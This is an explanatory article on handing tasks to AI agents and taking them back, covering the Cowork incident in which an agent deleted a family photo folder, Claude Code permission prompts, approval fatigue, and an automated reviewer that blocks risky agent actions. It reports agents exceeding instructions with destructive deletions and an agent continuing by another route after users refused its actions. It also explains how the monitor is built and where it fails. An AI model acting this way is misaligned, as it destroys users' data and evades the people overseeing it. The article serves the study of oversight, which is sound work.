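# Handoffs, supervision and error recovery with autonomous AI agents

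## Handing work to an agent and taking it back

An AI agent is software that takes a series of actions toward a goal a person has given it, and chooses some of those actions itself. Agents now write and run code, operate web browsers, manage cloud servers and drive cars. The user delegates a task, may watch some of the work, and sometimes has to take the task back and fix what went wrong. Psychologists and engineers studied much the same arrangement in cockpits and process plants decades before language models existed.

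Delegation begins with a handoff, the transfer of a task and control over it from a person to an agent or from an agent to a person. A takeover is a handoff in which a person takes control of a task an agent is working on. Recovery means noticing an error, stopping its spread, and restoring the earlier state or repairing the harm. How well these go depends partly on the interface, which determines what the person can see of the agent's work and how they can direct, stop or correct it. It also depends on infrastructure, meaning limits and safeguards that work whether or not anyone is paying attention. Examples include access rights, separate backups and sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict the files, networks and services an agent can reach).

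### The agent loop

The model inside an agent takes in and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, so the harness, the software around the model, carries out its actions and determines which of them need permission. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, a list of available tools and a description of the working environment into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the contents of a folder. The harness runs any requested tool call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, and control returns to the user.

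Bolin calls everything from the request to the closing message a turn. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, so most of the agent's work is already on the user's disk when the message appears. The loop ends the same way whether the message reports finished work or asks a question, so a person who has left the room must come back and read it to know which. The model works only from what is in the prompt. When a long task fills the available space, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost.

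An agent's autonomy depends largely on how long it runs before a person is next involved. If each tool call takes three seconds, a person who approves every call is involved every three seconds, while one who waits for the report on 200 calls is involved after ten minutes. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes how users can lengthen this interval further. In the simplest arrangement, the person writes a request, checks the result and writes the next request. The person can instead set a finishing condition in advance. A second model then tests that condition whenever the agent tries to stop, and sends it back to work until it meets the condition or reaches a cap on turns. A clock can also start the work in place of a person. In the most autonomous arrangement, schedules or incoming events start each run "with no human in real time"; the example is an agent that looks for bug reports every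 hour and fixes what it finds without stopping to ask permission. The same model could be used in all of these arrangements, with the user choosing how long it runs between human checks.

### One folder, from delegation to recovery

When Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026, the examples included the ordinary task of tidying a folder. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) described a system that plans and carries out a task inside a folder the user has opened to it, without waiting for step-by-step prompts, and reports its progress.

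To hand work to Cowork, the user grants access to a folder, which limits what the agent can reach, and types a request, which loosely defines what it should do there. In the demonstration in Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop*, the request is to evaluate the scattered files and organise them by their contents. Cowork is designed to need little supervision. According to the page, the user can "walk away" and start another task, and a grey dot appears in the sidebar when the agent needs attention. In the sample result, the agent sorts more than 180 items into five folders. It also removes three empty junk files and four empty folders, although the request did not mention deletion. The page says Cowork will ask before deleting anything that "looks important", but the model judges what looks important. The removals in the demonstration were harmless, but a user who had walked away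 would have learned of them afterwards, from the summary.

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. The agent asked permission to delete what it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed, according to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*. It then deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photographs. In a screenshot quoted by Futurism, the agent said that, while reorganising the photos, its script had run a forced delete command on a folder it took to be empty.

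The deletion was complete by the time Davidov took the task back, so he could only try to recover the files. The command had bypassed the Trash, and NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that neither Apple's Time Machine backup program nor standard disk recovery worked. Apple's support staff then pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days, and he got the photos back. This account relies on Davidov's own posts. AI Incident Database's *Nick Davidov* dates the event to 7 February 2026 and describes it as an allegation. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about Anthropic Claude Cowork* reports that, at Cowork's launch, Anthropic had suggested limiting the agent to a single folder and urged users to keep separate backups.

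Davidov's "yes" to the Office files was an approval. An approval is a person's decision about one proposed action, and the agent still has the task afterward. Approving one action is not the same as supervising the whole job, though the two are easy to confuse. The command that destroyed the photos was part of a different step, and his answer about temporary files did not limit it.

A user can interrupt an agent without taking over the task. According to Anthropic, pressing Escape in Claude Code cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting, while a correction typed without Escape is queued until the running calls finish. A queued correction therefore can't stop a deletion that is already running. A user who interrupts, adds a sentence and lets the agent continue has steered it. The user takes over only by then doing the work, or at least deciding each next step.

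In escalation, the agent or its harness passes a question or problem up to a person, as the grey dot does. Control moves only if someone takes it on, and an escalation that nobody sees leaves the task with no one in charge.

### What earlier research on automation found

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that a designer who tries to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leaves that operator the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. Usually these are monitoring the machine and, when something goes wrong, calling someone more experienced or taking over. Taking over is harder than doing the job continuously. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may now be inexperienced, and operators have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. Operators who control a plant by hand also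 maintain a mental picture of its state. Bainbridge noted that some came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build this picture.

Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. A more fundamental problem arises when a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and using more information than a person can. The person then cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

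In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects people's awareness of a situation. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reaches decisions from stored knowledge, and studied how people coped when it failed. Poor awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on the level of control they had kept, and the most likely cause was the shift from working on the problem to passively receiving answers. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In slides on the subject, Endsley divides it into detecting that the system has failed and understanding the state it is in. A loud alarm can help people detect the failure, but it doesn't help them understand the system's state.

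People also misjudge when to rely on a machine. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined "use" as voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, often because of false alarms. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without regard to how that affects the people who work with it. A permission prompt about a harmless command is a kind of false alarm, and it probably affects people in a similar way.

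After his scare, Davidov warned others not to let the agent near their file systems. Whether that is disuse or good sense depends on how reliable the agent is at this task. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds it and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse.

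Calibration alone is a coarse measure, so Lee and See added two more. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function, at a particular time, or to the system as a whole. Specificity seems the most useful of the three for agents. If an agent has sorted screenshots correctly fifty times, a person has good reason to trust it to sort screenshots but very little reason to trust it to delete folders. A trusting temperament is also not the same as overtrust. In one experiment Lee and See cite, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

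### When anyone can delegate in plain language

Bainbridge wrote about trained staff who ran a known process. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) says Cowork is for "anyone—not just developers". PPC Land's *Anthropic opens Claude Code's automation power to everyone with Cowork* notes that users now need natural-language instructions instead of programming expertise. The older findings probably still hold for these users, but several of the remedies do not.

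A plant operator can compare a temperature with its target, but a request like "Organise my desktop" has no target value, and the user may not know what a correct result is until they see a wrong one. The request can also be ambiguous. "Temporary" can describe a file's format or its importance to the family, and Anthropic warns that the agent may misinterpret an instruction and advises very clear guidance about deletion. A programmer might have recognised the forced delete command as dangerous, but a person who cannot read commands has to rely on the agent's description of what it is doing, which may be wrong. The agent that deleted the photos had mistaken their folder for an empty one. Bainbridge's main remedy was practice, on a simulator if necessary, but people don't train this way before asking an agent to tidy a downloads folder.

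These users can stop a task partway through, which a pilot in flight cannot do. A half-tidied folder, for example, can sit untouched for a week. But stopping does not undo what the agent has already done. Anthropic says that Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so that the user can rewind, but that no such checkpoint exists for actions on remote databases or other outside systems.

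### The time available for a takeover

Bainbridge sorted failures by speed. If the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can shut it down. If it fails within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and where that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. Together with Endsley's division between detecting and understanding, this gives a condition for a successful takeover:

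time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

Both sides of the condition are measured from the moment the error begins. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a person can act in time and still do the wrong thing. Applying it also requires deciding what counts as harm. If harm means the deletion of the photos, Davidov could not have noticed the error before the harm was done. If it means their permanent loss, iCloud's retention period extended the deadline to 30 days, which he met.

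An invented example illustrates the terms. A bookkeeper asks an agent to tidy a folder of scanned receipts and remove duplicates. The agent wrongly treats 600 receipts as duplicates because their file names match those of receipts from another year, and it permanently deletes one every two seconds. If nobody stops it, it will finish in 20 minutes. The bookkeeper checks on it after six minutes, spends three minutes comparing scans before she sees the mistake, and needs 15 seconds to find and use the stop control. By the time she stops the agent, 9 minutes 15 seconds after it began deleting, it has deleted 277 of the 600 receipts.

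| Arrangement | Deletion stops after | Receipts lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| She looks in after six minutes | 9 min 15 s | 277 |
| An alert reaches her 20 seconds in | 3 min 35 s | 107 |
| Same alert, but she stops the agent before investigating | 35 s | 17 |
| One command deletes everything in a second | 1 s | 600 |
| Deleted files stay in a trash folder for 30 days | 9 min 15 s | 0, if she restores them in time |

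The alert, a change to the interface, cuts the loss by more than half. Stopping before investigating helps more, because nothing more is lost while the folder is paused and she can take as long as she likes to understand it, unlike a driver who takes over a moving car. No alert is quick enough to stop the single fast command. The trash folder, a change to the infrastructure, works even though she is as slow as in the first row. It would also work against the fast command, provided the agent cannot bypass or empty it.

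## Approving and interrupting a coding agent: the evidence from Claude Code

People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can supervise it by answering permission prompts, each of which asks them to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Or they can switch on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking about each action, and interrupt when they see something wrong. Until August 2026, new sessions started with prompts on, so the agent stopped for approval before most actions that would edit a file, reach the network or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system, like the forced delete in the Davidov case). Because Anthropic runs the product, it can measure how people answer those prompts and how their answers change with practice.

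### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked auto-approval and interruptions in accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

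Most turns are too short to give anyone much chance to interrupt, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest stretches of unattended work grew. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The agent also hands control back on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 35% of its stops the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. People interrupted mostly to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others already had enough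 help or wanted to do the next step themselves. People therefore often interrupt for reasons other than having spotted an error. If the same mix of causes holds among experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent or supply missing context in about 3 turns in 100.

The same study estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions, such as emailing a customer, are irreversible. The figure comes from nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, and does not describe Claude Code. Claude rated the actions and could not reliably tell real ones from simulated ones. Even if that estimate is right, it amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. Whether an action can be reversed also depends on things outside the command. Davidov got his photographs back because of an iCloud retention period that nobody could have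 learned about from the prompt.

### Learning to monitor, or ceasing to look

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. A less flattering interpretation is that people get tired of prompts and stop looking, and that the extra interruptions are a by-product.

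The curves fit either account. Users who answer prompts can redirect the agent by refusing one, so without prompts they have to interrupt to make the same corrections. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed beginners towards approving. An account opened on 19 September needed nearly five sessions a day to reach 750 by the study's publication in February, and such heavy users may have differed from others from the start. Most importantly, neither curve measures how many turns users should have interrupted but didn't.

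Two surveys offer a way to test the accounts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In support of the monitoring account, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, but 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. At least ten people gave both answers, so for some respondents the answer must depend on the task. Of the respondents, 70.1% said they pay more attention when work is important or risky, and 31.8% said they pay less after the agent has performed reliably several times.

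Their answers about the prompts are less reassuring. Only 47.7% believed that they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests all looked alike. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. These are self-reports from volunteers recruited partly through professional contacts and online forums, and people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher.

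Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tested whether developers who give an agent more autonomy compensate by reviewing the remaining approval prompts more closely or by using more safeguards. They asked 203 developers how much autonomy they allowed in 11 kinds of work, how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review, and which safeguards they used. More autonomy was associated with less review in 48 of the 77 combinations of work and action, though the correlations were modest, and it had no significant association with any safeguard. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not significantly more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest.

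Yet 57% of the same developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. They intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. These reasons partly reconcile the two accounts, since people keep watching, but mostly to check that the agent is building the right thing, and they pay less attention to individual commands over time. But a dangerous command can be part of a task that is otherwise going as intended, as it was when Davidov's agent was tidying his desktop at his request.

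### How often people refuse

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026, reports 97%. Neither post explains how Anthropic calculated its figure, so the difference may not be a trend. Anthropic treats both figures as signs of approval fatigue, the habit of clicking through requests because there are so many.

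A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users approve commands without checking them. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its better evidence is that users reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions.

This comparison is loose, because many of the 39% are probably requests for a revision, with no danger involved. In Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, the option for refusing a plan reads "No, keep planning", and the user who picks it can tell the agent what to change. Still, users clearly engage with plans. A plan arrives before the edits begin, is written in ordinary prose, and concerns something they have opinions about. A permission prompt is usually a raw command on one line, which *Reframing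 LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks among the least informative presentations. For example, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show what the script does. Of the 290 reports of agents mishandling files studied in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involved prompts that were uninformative in this way, and 80 involved users who had auto-approved everything.

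Many users have also stopped receiving some of the prompts, because Claude Code lets them write allow-rules, which approve a class of commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, according to Anthropic. It reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter such as Python, although it is unclear from the wording whether these are shares of all users or only of the rule-writers. An interpreter rule is almost as broad in practice as allowing any command, because an agent that may run any Python program can write one that deletes a folder and then run it. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses nearly all permission checks.

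Once a user has allowed routine commands to run without a prompt, the remaining prompts ought to be for more doubtful commands, and one would expect people to refuse more of them. A 97% approval rate is therefore more worrying than it would be if everybody were still answering every prompt. It is still indirect evidence, because finding out whether people catch dangerous commands requires showing them dangerous commands.

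### What auto mode puts in the person's place

To address approval fatigue, Anthropic offers auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and allows or blocks them in place of the user. The harness first sorts out which actions need review. Read-only actions and most edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without it. The reasoning for the edits is that programmers can inspect them through version control, software that records earlier versions of a project. (A folder of photographs rarely has this protection.) Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder generally go to the reviewer.

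The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness strips out the agent's prose and the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It removed the results because they can contain hostile text from a web page or file. Without the results, the reviewer can't tell which folder a forced delete would remove if the agent names the folder only by a variable whose value came from an earlier command's output. Recent versions therefore block such a command until the user or the agent writes out the exact path.

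Review happens in two stages, starting with a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the reviewer rereads the same record and reasons about it before deciding. The rules cover actions such as production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The reviewer must also decide whether the user authorised the action. Under these rules, a request to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project) does not authorise deleting a batch of them from a shared server.

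When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another way to proceed. Entering auto mode suspends broad allow-rules because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the automated reviewer's decisions on the same commands.

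The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
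| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both the person and the reviewer had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the reviewer alone. The catch rate would have been 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone and 13.6% for the person alone.

People also did worst on the commands where their help was most needed, those that the reviewer missed. They caught 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it let through. If people and the reviewer had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. A second check is most useful when its failures differ from those of the first, but for these testers and commands the failures seem to have overlapped, perhaps because some commands looked harmless to both.

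Early in a session, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, while the reviewer's catch rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, which resembles the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited. Differences between testers could also explain some of the fall. Those who click quickly get through more prompts, so unless Anthropic placed the dangerous prompt at random, the testers who met it late may have been less careful from the start. The post does not describe how the study set the prompt's position.

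Fatigue explains the smaller part of the failure. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands, so on these figures, cutting the number of prompts would only raise the catch rate to 17%. The rest of the failure must have a cause that was present from the start. Testers may not have understood the commands, or may not have expected a prompt in a paid coding exercise to matter.

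### How far the result carries

That last possibility is a good reason to doubt the 13.6%. Testers were not working on their own projects, and a wrecked test environment would have mattered little to them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent runs in a controlled or isolated environment. The survey also found that 56.1% would never grant root access, which gives a program full control of the machine, and 69.2% were less likely to allow deletions than other actions. People like these would probably catch more than one dangerous command in seven when their own files were at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert than usual, and the survey recorded only what people said they would do. Even a catch rate three times as high would be less than half the reviewer's.

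The testers in the experiment also met the out-of-place command in somebody else's project, so they lacked a user's knowledge of what the agent had been asked to do. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions inside the company. The reviewer let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user who typed those words knows whether they meant that. The commands in the experiment were also visibly dangerous, whereas Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the harm in a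 command can lie in the code it calls, which automated reviewers of a command's text don't examine.

A catch rate also means little without the rate of false blocks, since a reviewer that refused everything would catch 100%. The August post gives no false-block rate for the reviewer or the testers, but the engineering post gives one for the reviewer. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5%. The second stage prevents most of these false blocks but raises the miss rate on the 52 overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

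Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A reviewer with the rates above would stop about 9 of the 10 and block about 40 harmless actions (0.4%), so roughly one block in five would be correct. A person with the testers' catch rate would stop one or two of the 10. Forty needless blocks seems acceptable, particularly as the agent usually only has to try again. The reviewer clearly doesn't catch 89% by refusing everything. But the two rates come from different versions of the system and different commands, and Anthropic's employees may not be typical users. Nobody has published both rates for both a person and the reviewer on the same work.

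Observational field data point the same way as the experiment but are weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was as serious as damage to a production system, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Because users chose their own mode, those in auto mode may have had different work, better backups or more skill. If blocked attempts also cause sessions to be flagged, auto mode's total will include many sessions in which nothing bad happened, which will lower its percentage. Some of the difference may also come from auto mode's suspension of broad allow-rules, which would have helped regardless of how good the reviewer's judgement was.

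Anthropic designed the comparison, sells the product and has an interest in longer unattended runs, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The finding about automated review is still strong enough to hold despite most of these objections. The finding about people is narrower. Testers with nothing of their own at stake mostly approved whatever the prompt contained. This is good evidence against relying on routine prompts, but weak evidence about an engineer who deliberately checks one important change.

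### When auto mode hands the work back

Auto mode pauses and permission prompts return if the reviewer blocks actions three times in a row or twenty times in a session. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the session total keeps rising until it reaches twenty. Users can't change either threshold.

The two thresholds detect different problems. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, twenty mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 actions, so a long, harmless session may eventually reach that limit. Three mistaken blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance. When three blocks do occur in a row, either the agent is repeatedly trying to cross the same boundary or the reviewer lacks some fact about the user's systems, which Anthropic considers the usual cause. The rule counts blocks regardless of severity, so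 a single blocked attempt to delete a production database produces a notification and an entry in a list of recent denials, but the agent keeps working.

The person who takes over gets the kind of prompt that testers handled badly, and may not have followed the session for an hour. In Endsley's terms, the pause alerts them to a problem but doesn't help them understand the state of the work. Their catch rate is probably higher than 13.6%, because the prompt is rare and follows a series of refusals, but Anthropic reports no figure for these prompts. A scheduled run may have no one to prompt, in which case the blocked action does not run and the agent carries on with the rest. An earlier design, described in the engineering post, ended the process.

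A refusal can also leave the user unsure what they have refused. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that Codex stopped asking after several refusals and continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. In auto mode, the agent is designed to look for another route. Users can state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer will block matching actions. But the reviewer rereads the limit from the transcript each time, so the limit can disappear when the harness summarizes a long conversation. A deny rule in the settings file does not depend on the transcript.

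Auto mode also reduces the handoffs that the agent itself starts. According to its documentation, it nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although the agent still asks when the user's instructions call for it. In February, Anthropic had described the agent's own stops as an important form of oversight. A user who no longer approves actions therefore also hears from the agent less often, and depends more on noticing trouble unprompted.

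Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, who had to enable it. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans, unless users or administrators had set another mode. In an update of 22 October, Anthropic said that most other Claude apps would follow on those plans the next week. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, while scripted runs and a configuration for health data still started with manual approval. New users therefore no longer begin by approving commands one at a time. The February curve started from that habit, so a repeat of the study would not measure the same thing.

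Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use. It concedes in its engineering post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The advice is consistent with the experiment only if people reviewing such changes behave very differently from the testers, and high stakes alone may not make them do so. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than the other developers did. Developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line displays of what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review, though the survey can't establish that the diffs made them careful.

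As a compromise, a user can stay in auto mode and add "ask" rules that force a prompt for a few named actions, such as pushing code to a shared repository. The prompts are then few enough to read, and they cover actions the user has already marked as important.

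## Checking finished work: a laboratory study of hidden defects

A user who lets an agent run without approving each action has to judge the work it hands back. Some errors are easy to notice because the program crashes or a test fails. A silent defect is an error in an agent's work that produces no failed check or warning, so people find it only if they look for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained silent defects and recorded how many the programmers found and fixed.

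The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much checking. Some had done so deliberately, on unimportant work or after the AI had got several things right. Others didn't realise how little they were checking until something went wrong. One recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers couldn't use interviews to count errors that people never noticed, so they then ran an experiment in which they knew where the errors were.

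### Code that passes its checks

The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old, and most rated their skill in Python, the study's programming language, as intermediate. In each of six short tasks, they asked a coding agent to write one function, and the agent put its code straight into the file. They could then read or edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, or reopen the task description. Before they could hand in the code, it had to pass automatic tests they could not see. The researchers warned them at the start that these tests covered only basic functionality.

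The researchers controlled what the agent first produced. Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, one task came with correct code, one with code that passed the tests but had a silent defect, and one with a visible failure, where the tests failed and a comment described the problem. The order varied between participants. Between rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions.

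The Billing task shows how a defect can pass the supplied tests. The function had to work out what each member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The defective code also ignored refunds. If a member has an approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25, the total is $40 with or without the defect. If a member has an approved charge of $40 and a $40 refund, the total should be zero, but the defective code gives $40. The supplied tests cannot have included a case like the second one, or the code would have failed them. A participant who tested a cancelled charge would have checked a real requirement without learning whether the code handled refunds correctly.

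### How many defects people found

Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a usable outcome, or 39%. The rate varied widely between defects. Nine of 12 participants resolved the one in Billing, but only one of 12 resolved the one in Conflicts, a task about merging overlapping classes in a timetable. The Conflicts code also merged back-to-back classes, because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". The 39% applies only to these six defects, and a different selection could easily have produced a much higher or lower figure.

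Success rose with programming skill, from 16.7% among self-described beginners to 39.1% among intermediate and 57.1% among advanced programmers. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of each increase is uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so although experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, this may not help them find silent defects.

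Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for missed ones, and it fell only slightly in the second round, after people had seen their mistakes. If a company had required a second review whenever a programmer's confidence was 3 or lower, that rule would have flagged 9 of the 43 pieces of defective code in this experiment.

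Time was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of checking would have found the missed defects. Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate, which the researchers recorded with smart glasses and a watch, did not reliably distinguish successes from misses.

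### Where checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work, measured by their ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to gather evidence, such as reading the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the defect. Someone who reruns the supplied Billing example five times and confidently hands in the code scores well on perceived and behavioural oversight but has no effective oversight.

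Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat better than ratings of confidence at indicating whether someone had resolved a defect, but only when the researchers compared each person's own ratings. The 16 participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But they gave these ratings after the task, and finding a bug may itself make people feel thorough.

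To see where checking failed, the researchers traced all 71 cases from participants' messages, tests and edits.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only generic extra checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not one that would reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
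| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory tests, so few of the misses came from skipping the check. In 29 of the 43 misses, they never tested a specific requirement. Typical generic checks were rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, which left the agent to check the code as well as write it. Asking an agent for tests can still be useful, but the user needs to know which requirements those tests don't cover.

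The problem was different in the five cases where people had the evidence in front of them. Someone who sees a result of $40 can recognize the Billing defect only if they know the result should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could point out untested requirements and help people interpret results, but they did not test such a tool.

The resolution rate rose from 27.8% in the first round (10 of 36) to 51.4% in the second (18 of 35). Participants made extra checks about as often as before, in just over 91% of cases, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Their checks also seem to have become better targeted, though that change was not statistically significant. Practice and the results participants saw between rounds may both have helped. One participant said that a failure in the first round had made them suspect "a trap in the questions".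 People at work are rarely told promptly which silent defects they missed, so the first-round figure is probably closer to ordinary conditions. On the other hand, another participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes.

### Whether a visible failure keeps people alert

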